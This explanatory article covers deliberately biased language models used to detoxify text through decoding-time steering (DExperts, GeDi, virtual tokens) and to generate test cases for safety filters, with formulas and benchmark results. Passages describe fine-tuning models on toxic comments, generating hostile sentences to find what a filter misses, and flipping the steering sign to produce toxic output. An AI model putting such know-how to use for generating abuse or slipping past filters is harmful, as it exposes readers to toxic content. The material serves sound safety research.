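# Deliberately biased language models in controlled text generation and safety-filter testing

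## What is a deliberately biased language model, and where does it enter text generation?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Developers usually train such programs on very large collections of writing, then try to suppress the insults and stereotypes learned from it. A deliberately biased language model is one that developers train or prompt to produce text with an unwanted quality, such as insults, threats or prejudice. Most do this to make another model safer or to test the software that screens another model's output.

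A deliberately biased language model can help prevent toxic text that simpler methods miss. In *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues took GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, and set the probability of every word on a list of slurs and profanities to zero. Before the ban, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 48 percent of harmless-looking prompts. Afterward, it did so for 43 percent. A model trained on toxic text can detect what a word list misses, because it gives an ordinary word a higher probability where that word is likely to lead to something toxic. Comparing its probabilities with those of a more ordinary model shows which possible next words are more typical of toxic text. A program can then steer the model writing the text away from those words, as Liu, Sap and colleagues did in *DEXPERTS* (2021). The program uses only the biased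 model's probabilities, so the reader never sees text written by that model.

### From scores to words

Language models work with tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and a typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. A single token can change where a sentence is heading. In a prompt from Liu and colleagues, "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", the next token "his" may lead to the man reaching for his coat, while "her" may lead to an assault.

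For each token in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of all the results:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With an invented vocabulary of five tokens and invented logits, the arithmetic looks like this:

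| Next token | Logit | Probability | After nucleus sampling at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| her | 3.0 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| his | 2.5 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| the | 2.0 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| a | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| although | −1.0 | 0.01 | 0 |

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding the same amount to all five changes nothing. Changing a single logit, however, changes every probability. If the logit of "her" drops from 3.0 to 2.0, its probability falls from 0.47 to about 0.25, while that of "his" rises from 0.29 to about 0.41. A biased model enters text generation at this stage. Its predictions change the logits of the model that is writing the text (the base model) before the softmax converts them to probabilities.

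The program still has to choose a token. Always searching for the most probable text works badly. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) shows GPT-2 repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over under such a search. Drawing at random from the full distribution also works badly. The thousands of tokens in the tail are each improbable, but their combined probability is high enough that one is soon drawn, and the text drifts into nonsense.

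Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, discards the rest and rescales the probabilities of the tokens it keeps. With the share set at 0.9, "her" and "his" together reach only about 0.75, so the set must also include "the", which brings the total to 0.93. Dividing the three probabilities by that total gives the last column of the table. The program draws one of the three at random, appends it to the prompt and starts again for the next token. The size of the set changes at each step. It may contain a single token where the context leaves little choice, and Holtzman and colleagues give its usual upper limit as about a thousand.

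### Three ways to make one

The most direct way to bias a language model is to train it further on text with the unwanted quality. This adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, until such text becomes more probable. Liu and colleagues did this with about 160,000 toxic reader comments, and Gehman and colleagues did it to GPT-2 with toxic web documents. After the GPT-2 training, the share of harmless prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 rose from 48 to 77 percent. With no prompt, the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 rose from 33 to 93 percent. Training GPT-2 on non-toxic documents instead lowered the share for harmless prompts from 48 to 23 percent.

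A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and train a small add-on, a set of extra numbers that alters the model's internal calculations. The add-on is often a hundredth of the model's size or less, and removing it restores the original model. One stored copy of the model can therefore produce both the ordinary and the biased predictions, though the program must run it twice for each token.

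Prompting can bias a model without any training. An instruction, a description of the unwanted quality or a sample of hostile text goes before the passage, and the model continues accordingly. Gehman and colleagues showed how strongly context alone can affect output, though they were not trying to build a biased model. GPT-2, with its weights unchanged, produced toxic text at least once in 25 tries for 88 percent of toxic prompts, against 48 percent of non-toxic ones. CTRL, another model of the period, showed nearly the same gap (82 against 44 percent) even in a mode that imitates Wikipedia.

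### Three jobs

In steering, the biased model runs alongside the base model and supplies logits at every step. If it gives "her" more weight than "his" after the prompt above, the program lowers the base model's logit for "her" before drawing the next token. A biased model used this way is called an anti-expert. Some methods pair it with an expert, a model trained on text with the desired quality.

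A biased model can also help locate unwanted wording in existing text. A program runs the text through a biased model and an ordinary one, or through one model under two conditions, and compares the probabilities for each token. A token that is much more probable under the biased model than under the ordinary one is a candidate for review or replacement.

A biased model can also write test cases for a safety filter, which is a classifier that accepts or rejects text or scores how harmful it is. The tester has the model generate hostile sentences and checks which ones the filter lets through. The sentences must be fluent and varied, or the test will cover only attacks that no person would bother to write. Steering instead uses the differences between the biased model's predictions and an ordinary model's, so a biased model that writes poorly can still be useful if those differences are on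 the right tokens.

### The prompts and the two toxicity measures

Studies of steering have mostly used the same tools, including prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection by Gehman and colleagues. They drew sentences from a large corpus of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scored each sentence for toxicity between 0 and 1 with an automatic classifier. Toxic sentences are rare in web text, so they took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale. They cut each sentence in half, kept the first half as a prompt, and scored the halves separately. The published collection has 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones, with an average length of about twelve tokens.

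In the standard test, a model generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, using nucleus sampling at 0.9, and the classifier scores each continuation. Average maximum toxicity is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. For two prompts whose highest scores are 0.9 and 0.2, the average maximum toxicity is 0.55 and the toxicity probability is 0.5. GPT-2 had an average maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 on the non-toxic prompts, and 0.75 and 0.88 on the toxic ones.

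Both measures are based on the worst of 25 attempts, which makes them easy to misread. If every continuation had the same 2.6 percent risk of being toxic, the toxicity probability would be 0.48, so a score of 0.48 does not mean that half of the model's output is toxic.

### Perplexity

A model could score perfectly on toxicity by writing gibberish, so researchers also check fluency, usually through perplexity. A second language model, the reference, reads the finished text and assigns a probability to each token in turn. For a text of $n$ tokens, perplexity is

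$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for everything before token $x_i$. If the reference model gave every token a probability of 1 in 25, the perplexity would be 25. Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, as the reference and got 25.45 for the unsteered output of its smaller sibling, GPT-2 Large.

Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, but only down to a point. Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated, so repetitive text can have very low perplexity. They argued that good output should have a perplexity close to that of human writing. Liu and colleagues guarded against this problem by also counting the distinct words and word sequences in the continuations.

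### What "toxic" means in these experiments

Liu and colleagues trained their models on comments from Civil Comments, a commenting plug-in. About 50 English-language news sites used it between 2015 and 2017, according to Hugging Face's *civil comments* (2020), the documentation of one public copy of the data. When the company closed, it released the archive, and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, paid people to label it. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that ten annotators rated each comment, and that some comments went to more than 100. A comment's toxicity value is the fraction of its annotators who called it toxic. About 8 percent of the roughly two million comments are labeled toxic.

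Liu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators had marked it toxic, and as non-toxic only if none had. That gave them the 160,000 toxic comments and about 1.4 million non-toxic ones. They left out comments that only a minority of annotators had marked toxic, so the two models learned from the clear cases.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, who released the labelled data for Jigsaw, defined toxicity in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) as anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" that would make someone want to leave a conversation. They called the judgement inherently subjective, and later work supports this. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared classifiers trained on ratings from different groups of annotators. The classifier trained on LGBTQ annotators' ratings was better than the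 control at ranking harmless comments containing "queer" below toxic comments without the word, while the one trained on African American annotators' ratings was worse. "Toxic" in this literature therefore means that certain annotators, or a classifier trained on annotators' labels, marked a text as toxic.

### The Perspective API and its closure

Nearly all the published scores come from the Perspective API, a classifier that Jigsaw launched as an online service in 2017 and offered for free. It takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Gehman and colleagues compared the scores with their own judgements and found 88 percent agreement on 100 web documents, but 80 percent on 100 texts written by GPT-2. The steering experiments use the API on machine-written text, where it was weaker.

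Gehman and colleagues treated the score as the probability that a text is toxic, since Jigsaw had calibrated the classifier. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw calibrated it on a collection in which half the texts were toxic, which resembles no real body of comments. Suppose a score of 0.8 is exactly right for such a collection. If only 8 percent of comments are toxic, as in the Jigsaw data, the same score means a probability of about 0.26 by Bayes' rule, provided the classifier otherwise behaves the same way. The scores can still rank texts, but the 0.5 threshold is a convention.

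Liu and colleagues state clearly that human annotators labelled the comments used to train the expert and anti-expert in DExperts, and that Perspective scored the system's output. Hartmann and colleagues, however, list DExperts among the methods whose training labels came from Perspective, which would mean that the same classifier supplied the training labels and scored the output. Perspective did select the training text for one of the rival methods in the comparison. DExperts still has some circularity, since Jigsaw oversaw both the human labels and the classifier.

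Perspective is still running, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day of service. Jigsaw is taking no new requests for access after February 2026 and is not helping users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues were still collecting scores from Perspective in late August.

Long before the announcement, scores from different years were hard to compare because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without numbering its versions. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and found that the number of toxic prompts had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676, although the prompts were unchanged. Published results for a steering method called UDDIA had listed its average maximum toxicity as 0.332, beside older results copied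 from Liu and colleagues. A few months later the same UDDIA outputs scored 0.236, but when every method was rescored, UDDIA compared less favorably with the others than the published table had suggested. A difference between two methods is trustworthy only if both sets of outputs were scored at about the same time.

After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to use it to rescore and correct an old comparison. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its mid-2026 scores for 5.9 million texts in 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts and the Civil Comments data. Researchers can use the archive to check how closely a replacement classifier agrees with Perspective on the same texts, but it won't contain scores for text that models write in 2027. To compare a new steering method with older methods, researchers will need to run the older ones again and have one fixed classifier or human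 judges score all the outputs.

The available replacements also have problems. Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, inherits its definition of toxicity. The model behind OpenAI's moderation service may change while the service's name stays the same, as happened with Perspective. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two filters with downloadable weights, take their definition of harm from a written prompt, so laboratories that word the prompt differently measure different things.

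## How does subtracting a toxic model's predictions make text less toxic?

In 2021, Liu and colleagues published DExperts, short for "decoding-time experts", a method for steering a language model without changing its weights. They tested it mainly on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights. Far more capable models replaced GPT-2 long ago, so the scores below are historical. The DExperts formula is still in use, and it is a simple example of how a deliberately biased model can make another model's output safer.

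At each step, three models read the same text and compute their logits: the base model, an expert trained on non-toxic reader comments, and an anti-expert trained on toxic ones. The program subtracts the anti-expert's logit from the expert's, multiplies the difference by the steering strength α, and adds the result to the base model's logit. The softmax then turns the sums into probabilities:

$$\tilde{P} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\right)$$

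$z$ stands for the base model's logits, $z^{+}$ for the expert's and $z^{-}$ for the anti-expert's. When α is 0, the formula gives the base model's own probabilities, and a larger α moves the result further from them.

The expert and the anti-expert both learned from comments under news articles, so both give high probability to the same subjects, slang and complaints about politicians. Subtracting the anti-expert's logits from the expert's cancels most of this overlap. This leaves mainly the difference between toxic and harmless comments, and only that difference changes the base model's logits.

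### A worked example

This example uses the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed" and a vocabulary of only three tokens. The logits are invented, and α is 2.

| Next token | Base logit | Expert logit | Anti-expert logit | Expert minus anti-expert | Steered logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| his | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| her | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
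| the | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The base model gives "his" and "her" equal probability. After steering, "his" is about 20 times as probable as "her". The probability of "the" also rises, although the expert gives "the" and "her" the same logit. Only the anti-expert gives those two tokens different logits, with "her" much higher than "the".

The result depends heavily on the steering strength, α. With α at 1 instead of 2, "her" would keep a probability of 0.14. The penalty also applies to "her" regardless of what would have followed it, so a continuation in which the man grabs her coat and hands it to her is suppressed as much as one in which he assaults her.

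### The same formula as a ratio of probabilities

The formula has an equivalent form that is easier to interpret. The softmax defines the probability of a token $v$ as $e^{z_v}$ divided by a total, $Z$, which is the same for every token. So $e^{z_v} = Z \cdot P(v)$, and the same holds for the expert and the anti-expert with their own totals, $Z^{+}$ and $Z^{-}$. Raising *e* to the power of the steered logit gives

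$$e^{z_v + \alpha(z_v^{+} - z_v^{-})} = Z\,P(v)\left(\frac{Z^{+}P^{+}(v)}{Z^{-}P^{-}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The three totals do not depend on $v$, so they disappear when the softmax rescales the results to add up to 1. That leaves

$$\tilde{P}(v) \propto P(v)\left(\frac{P^{+}(v)}{P^{-}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where the symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The program multiplies the base model's probability for each token by a factor that depends on how much more typical the token is of non-toxic comments than of toxic ones.

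In the example, the expert assigns "his" a probability of 0.45 and the anti-expert assigns it 0.23. The ratio is about 1.95, and because α is 2, we square it to get a factor of 3.8. For "her", the two probabilities are 0.27 and 0.63, so the factor is 0.19. Multiplying the base probabilities by these factors and rescaling gives the same 0.71, 0.04 and 0.26 as before.

Combining models by multiplying their probabilities is called a product of experts, a technique that Geoffrey Hinton described in 2002. If one model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.001, the average is about 0.25, but the product is 0.0005. In a product, one very low probability is enough to make a token rare. The anti-expert's probability is in the denominator, so a token becomes rare when the anti-expert gives it a high probability.

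### Why the program discards unlikely tokens first

Ratios are unreliable for rare tokens. Suppose the expert gives a token a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the anti-expert gives it 1 in 10 million. Both training sets may contain too few examples of the token for the difference to be meaningful, yet the ratio is 100, and with α at 2 the program would multiply the token's probability by 10,000. A vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens has many such cases.

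Liu and colleagues therefore apply nucleus sampling to the base model, again with a share of 0.9, before they combine it with the other two. The program sets the logits of the discarded tokens to minus infinity, so their probability is zero whatever the expert and anti-expert predict. It then adds the steering term to the remaining logits and draws a token from the result without cutting the list again. In the example, "his" and "her" together reach only 0.84, so "the" also stays in the set.

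Steering can only shift probability among tokens that are already plausible under the base model. This restriction protects fluency but limits the method. If every plausible token leads to toxic text, the program will still choose one, and if there is only one plausible token, α has no effect.

### Training the expert and the anti-expert

Liu and colleagues trained the anti-expert on the 160,000 toxic comments (about 10 million tokens) and the expert on the 1.4 million non-toxic ones (about 92 million tokens). They trained three versions of each model, starting from GPT-2 Small (124 million weights), Medium (355 million) and Large. Each version went through its data once, on a single graphics processor. The smallest anti-expert took 18 minutes to train and the largest took an hour and 37 minutes. The largest expert took more than 14 hours because its data set was much larger.

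They chose an α of 2 after comparing toxicity and perplexity at values from 1 to 2.2. Across that range, lower toxicity consistently came with lower fluency. One of their sample prompts describes a woman watching a man after a visit to a photo booth. Unsteered GPT-2 continued it with a sex scene. With α at 1, the continuation had no swearing or sex but included a stereotype, with the man going about his chores "like a good girlfriend should". With α at 2, he played drums on a rooftop patio with his band. These are single samples, so they illustrate the effect but don't measure it.

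### Results on 10,000 prompts

In their main test, Liu and colleagues ran the standard procedure on 10,000 random non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and compared DExperts with several other methods, including DAPT and GeDi. DAPT (domain-adaptive pretraining) trains the base model further on the 2 percent of web documents that Perspective scored as least toxic. GeDi uses a language model to classify possible next tokens. The last column of the table measures variety as the number of distinct three-word sequences in the continuations relative to their length.

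| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| Expert writing alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, both models, small | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.83 |
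| DExperts, both models, medium | 0.307 | 0.125 | 32.51 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, both models, large | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |

When both large models steered generation, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 52 percent to about 13 percent. Perplexity rose from 25 to 32, and variety hardly changed. DAPT still produced toxic text for 36 percent of the prompts, even though it was trained on text selected using Perspective.

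When the expert, a model trained only on harmless comments, wrote the text itself, the toxicity probability fell only to 0.464, and perplexity rose to 41. Steering with the anti-expert alone lowered the toxicity probability to 0.191. This suggests that the anti-expert accounts for most of the reduction in toxicity in DExperts, but it doesn't prove it, because the comparison has no run in which the expert adjusted another model's logits without an anti-expert.

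The size of the paired models made little difference to toxicity. The small pair, built from models with less than a sixth of GPT-2 Large's weights, gave the lowest toxicity but higher perplexity.

### What human readers noticed

Liu and colleagues did not trust the classifier on its own, so they also paid raters to compare texts. For 120 of the prompts, they compared DExperts with GPT-2 and three other methods, using two pairs of continuations per prompt and method, or 960 pairs in total. Three people judged each pair on which text was less toxic, which was more fluent and which followed better from the prompt, and they could call the texts equal.

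The raters judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 10 percent more often than the reverse, and about equally fluent. They also judged DExperts less toxic than each of the other methods more often than the reverse. The 10 percent gap can't be compared directly with the fall in toxicity probability from 52 to 13 percent, because toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25 continuations, while the raters saw one continuation from each model. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026), a replication with GPT-2 Small, found that only about 4 percent of unsteered continuations of non-toxic prompts scored above 0.5 for toxicity. So in most pairs, probably neither text was toxic by the classifier's standard, and the raters would have seen little difference in toxicity.

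### How few toxic comments are enough

A developer who wants to steer a model away from something unusual, such as insults aimed at one profession, won't have 160,000 labeled examples of it. Liu and colleagues therefore trained new pairs of models on five smaller amounts of text, from about 41,000 tokens to about 10 million, and tested them on 1,000 prompts.

The smallest training set had about 650 comments, less than half a percent of the toxic data. Training on it took about three minutes on one graphics processor, but it reduced average maximum toxicity from 0.527 to roughly the level of GeDi, the strongest of the other methods. Toxicity kept falling as the data grew. The expert also needed an equal amount of non-toxic text, but such text is usually much easier to find.

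So little text was probably enough because GPT-2 had already learned to write insults from the web. A few hundred comments could make such language more probable without teaching it from scratch. The experiment measured only the outcome, so this explanation is an interpretation.

### The anti-expert without an expert

If no expert is available, the program can use the base model in its place. Replacing $z^{+}$ with $z$ in the formula gives

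$$\tilde{P} = \mathrm{softmax}\left((1+\alpha)\,z - \alpha\,z^{-}\right)$$

When α is 2, the program triples the base model's logits and subtracts twice the anti-expert's. In the three-token example, this gives "his" a probability of 0.79 and "her" and "the" 0.11 each. The probability of "her" falls, as intended, but so does the probability of "the", even though the anti-expert gives "the" the lowest logit of the three. When the formula included an expert, the probability of "the" rose to 0.26.

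Part of the reason is that tripling the base logits also triples the differences between them. Suppose the anti-expert gave all three tokens the same logit, and so carried no information about toxicity here. The probabilities would still change from 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16 to 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The distribution becomes sharper, which means that probable tokens become more probable and the others almost disappear. Sampling from sharper distributions produces more similar continuations, which may help explain why variety fell from 0.85 to 0.73 in the experiment.

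That explanation comes from reading the formula. Liu and colleagues instead say that contrasting the base model with the anti-expert is less effective than contrasting the expert with the anti-expert. The expert and the anti-expert were both trained on reader comments, so they differ mostly in toxicity. GPT-2, the base model, was trained on web pages of all kinds. Subtracting the anti-expert's predictions from GPT-2's therefore pushes the text away from insults, but also from everything else that distinguishes reader comments from other web text.

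Both effects may be at work. Sharpening depends on how far the anti-expert's logits differ from the base model's. Where the two agree, the extra terms cancel and the base probabilities do not change. Sharpening also cannot explain why perplexity doubled to 52, because drawing more often from the base model's most probable tokens should make text more predictable to a related model like GPT-2 XL, which would lower perplexity. The weaker contrast explains the rise better.

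The anti-expert-only version still had a lower toxicity probability than GeDi and DAPT, and it needs no examples of acceptable text. This is useful when people can collect examples of what they want to avoid but can't easily define what they want instead.

### Steering away from a quality is different from steering toward its opposite

Avoiding toxicity does not determine what a model will write instead, so Liu and colleagues also studied sentiment control, where text can be steered towards either of two clear poles. They trained one model on about 5,000 positive film reviews and another on about 4,700 negative ones, again starting from GPT-2. To make text more positive, they used the positive model as the expert and the negative model as the anti-expert.

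The hardest test used 2,500 sentence openings from web pages for which all 25 of GPT-2's continuations had been negative. Another test used 5,000 neutral openings, which had led to positive and negative continuations about equally often. A separate classifier labeled each new continuation as positive or negative.

| Method | Positive continuations of neutral prompts | Positive continuations of negative prompts | Perplexity |
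|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.3 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.7% | 4.4% | 46.0 |
| DExperts, both models | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.8 |
| Positive expert writing alone | 79.8% | 43.8% | 64.3 |

Subtracting the negative model's predictions made only 4.4 percent of the continuations of negative prompts positive. Also adding the positive model's predictions raised this to 36.4 percent. Some of the gap could come from the different steering strengths (α), which were 2 for the negative model alone and 3.2 for both models. But perplexity was almost identical in the two runs, so using both models produced much more positive text with about the same loss of fluency.

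The formula suggests why avoiding toxicity is easier than making text positive. If the program lowers the probability of "terrible" after "The food was", the lost probability goes to other words the base model considers likely, which after a gloomy opening may be "cold" or "late". Nothing in the calculation favors "delicious". Detoxification only requires the text to be non-toxic, so a dull sentence about car keys counts as a full success.

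The positive expert did better on negative prompts when it wrote the text itself, with 43.8 percent positive, but it wrote less well. Liu and colleagues show it completing a sentence about trust in automation with "the emotions and ideas in the heart of the story", as if reviewing a film. DExperts continued the same sentence with remarks about research and business. Both sentiment models had learned the language of film reviews, so subtraction removed most of it and left the difference in sentiment. The same cancellation makes a pair of comment models useful against toxicity.

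One weakness of the test is that the classifier was trained on the same collection of film reviews as the two sentiment models. Human raters gave some independent support, because they also judged DExperts better than the other methods at turning negative openings positive.

Setting α to −3.2 reversed the effect of the sentiment models, and the share of positive continuations after positive openings fell from 99 to 36 percent. A negative α would also make the toxicity models produce toxic text, a danger that Liu and colleagues acknowledged.

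### Other base models and the shared vocabulary

The program adds and subtracts logits token by token, so all the models must have the same vocabulary in the same order. If entry 500 is "her" in the base model and "tax" in the anti-expert, the program lowers the probability of "her" whenever the anti-expert predicts "tax". The models can otherwise differ in size, design and training.

This let Liu and colleagues steer a model they could not download. GPT-3 Ada, one of the smaller models in OpenAI's GPT-3 series, had the same vocabulary as GPT-2, so the existing GPT-2 experts worked with it. OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and the program chose among those. Toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111, about the same result as with GPT-2. But the method needs at least some of the base model's probabilities, so it cannot steer a service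 that returns only finished text.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, applied the same formula, with α at 1, to Meta's Llama 2 models. Their expert was a 7-billion-weight version trained as a chat assistant, and their anti-expert was the same model before that training. On ToxiGen, a collection of hateful statements about minority groups that a model should decline to continue, the untuned 70-billion-weight model produced toxic text 67 percent of the time. Steering reduced this to zero, so the formula works on models nearly a hundred times the size of GPT-2 Large. But nobody had trained this anti-expert to be toxic, and the small chat model also scored zero on its own, so the result is little evidence of whether a deliberately toxic anti-expert would still help at that size.

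Developers of different model families usually choose different vocabularies, which has prevented many models from being combined. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, solve this by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes, the small units in which computers store text. Every token is a string of bytes, and there are only 256 possible bytes. Their program calculates the probability of each possible next byte by adding up the probabilities of the tokens that would produce it. All the models' predictions then cover the same 256 bytes, so they can be combined with the usual arithmetic.

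They used it to steer Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion weights, with two models from another family, OLMo 2, that have about 1 billion each. The expert had been trained to follow instructions, and the anti-expert had not. Steering raised Llama's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 55 to 77 percent, while the small expert alone reached 52 percent. They did not test toxicity. The models no longer have to share a vocabulary, but the method is slower because the program generates each character separately, and an English token averages about four and a half characters.

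### A rerun in 2026

DExperts did much worse in a recent test under different conditions. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, reran it on GPT-2 Large and rescored all the methods because Perspective had changed since 2021. They generated three continuations for each of 1,199 especially difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. DExperts lowered the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation only from 64 to 56 percent. On two easier collections of prompts, it lowered the share from 7.2 to 5.7 percent and from 1.4 to 0.8 percent.

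These figures don't contradict the 2021 results, because almost everything about the test was different. The prompts were so provocative that unsteered GPT-2 Large, sampled 25 times in the ordinary way, wrote toxic text for 99 percent of them. The main test also used a temperature of 0.1. The program divides the logits by the temperature before the softmax, so this setting makes every gap between logits ten times as wide. A token that leads by one point becomes about 22,000 times as probable as its rival, and the program picks the top token almost every time. Steering then has an effect only when it changes which token comes first. Saglam and Kalogerias give a similar explanation for the poor results of another method, SASA, and it may apply to DExperts too.

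The rerun also put GeDi ahead of DExperts, which had clearly beaten it in 2021. GeDi reduced the toxic share to 25 percent, though its text had a perplexity of 7.5, against 4.2 for DExperts. Saglam and Kalogerias tested newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families as well, but left DExperts out of those comparisons. The published expert and anti-expert for DExperts were built for GPT-2, and the researchers did not train new ones.

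## Does the unwanted voice need a separately trained model?

DExperts runs three models for every token, two of them specially trained, but the steering formula needs only two sets of predictions that differ mainly in the unwanted quality. A separately trained anti-expert is one source of such predictions. Researchers have also used one model trained with two labels, a hundred trained vectors, a written instruction, or the middle layers of the base model.

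### One model with two labels

In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) trained a single model to make both the wanted and the unwanted predictions. They put a class label in front of every training example, so the trained model makes non-toxic text more likely after one label and toxic text more likely after the other. They trained GPT-2 Medium this way and used it to steer GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. For each token, the program runs GPT-2 XL once and the smaller model twice, once per label.

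The program then uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely the text is to be non-toxic if a given token comes next:

$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\prod_{j=1}^{t} P(x_j \mid x_{<j}, c)}{\sum_{c' \in \{c,\bar{c}\}} P(c')\prod_{j=1}^{t} P(x_j \mid x_{<j}, c')}$$

Here $c$ is the non-toxic label and $\bar{c}$ the toxic one. $P(c)$ is the probability of the label before any text, which is one half if both labels are equally common. Each product is the probability of the whole text, including the candidate token, under one label. The program already has the factors for the earlier tokens, so two runs of the small model can score every candidate token. An ordinary classifier would have to read the text again for each candidate, which Krause and colleagues estimate would take about 10,000 times as much computation.

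Finally, the program multiplies the base model's probability by the class probability, raised to a power ω that does the work of the steering strength:

$$\tilde{P}(x_t) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,P(c \mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}$$

The three-token example from the preceding section shows how this differs from DExperts. Suppose the expert's and the anti-expert's probabilities are the predictions under the two labels, and the text so far is equally probable under both. The class probability for "his" is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.23), or 0.66. It is also 0.66 for "the", and 0.30 for "her". With ω at 2, the probability of "her" falls from 0.42 to 0.13, compared with 0.04 under DExperts with α at 2.

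The class probability also depends on the earlier text. In the example, "his" is about 5 times as probable as "her". If the earlier text were 99 times as probable under the toxic label, "his" would be about 20 times as probable, the same as in DExperts. If it were 99 times as probable under the non-toxic label, "his" would be 1.04 times as probable as "her", because the text as a whole would still seem harmless with either token. Under this rule, GeDi is weakest where a single word makes a harmless sentence toxic. Krause and colleagues correct for the length of the text, which reduces the influence of the earlier words.

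They also trained the model to assign each training text to the right class, in addition to predicting the next token. This made it better at classifying but less fluent, which matters little for a model that only steers another. They found that subject matter cancelled out, as Liu and colleagues later found with DExperts. A model trained on film reviews turned the openings of book chapters into film reviews when it generated text by itself, but when it steered GPT-2 XL, the text still read like a book and took on the chosen tone.

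GeDi replaces two trained models with one, but the developer still has to adjust all of that model's weights and collect labeled examples of both wanted and unwanted text. It also did worse than DExperts in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

### Toxic training text from GPT-2 itself

Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Leashing the Inner Demons*, also trained a separate model, but on GPT-2's own output instead of the human-labeled comments used for DExperts. They gave GPT-2 the 5,000 most toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, under many sampling settings, and collected 130,000 continuations. They then trained GPT-2 Small on these texts.

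Xu and colleagues use an unusually severe steering rule, which sets the weight on the base model's logits to zero. GPT-2 Large supplies its 10, 20 or 40 most probable tokens, and the program chooses among them using only the toxic model's logits with the sign reversed. In the three-token example, where the toxic model's logits are 1, 2 and 0.5, "his" would get a probability of 0.33, "her" 0.12 and "the" 0.55. The word "the" is the least likely of the three under the base model, and it becomes the most likely choice only because the toxic model also gives it the lowest logit.

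With ten candidates per step, the average toxicity score fell from 0.22 to 0.14 on creative-writing prompts and from 0.49 to 0.26 on the very toxic ones. These are averages over single texts, so they aren't comparable with the worst-of-25 scores. Wording variety, which Xu and colleagues count as a sign of quality, rose by about half on the creative-writing prompts. But choosing words to which a language model assigns low probability produces varied text whether or not it makes sense, and they did not report perplexity. One of their selected samples reads, in full, "This week has reminded white folks everywhere."

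### A hundred virtual tokens

A language model converts each token it reads into a vector, a list of numbers. A virtual token is a vector that does not correspond to any word. The developer places it before the prompt and trains its numbers while keeping the model's weights fixed. In *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained 100 virtual tokens for GPT-2 Large on about 160,000 toxic comments from the Civil Comments data and no non-toxic text. Each virtual token has 1,280 numbers, so together they add 128,000 numbers to a model with 774 million weights.

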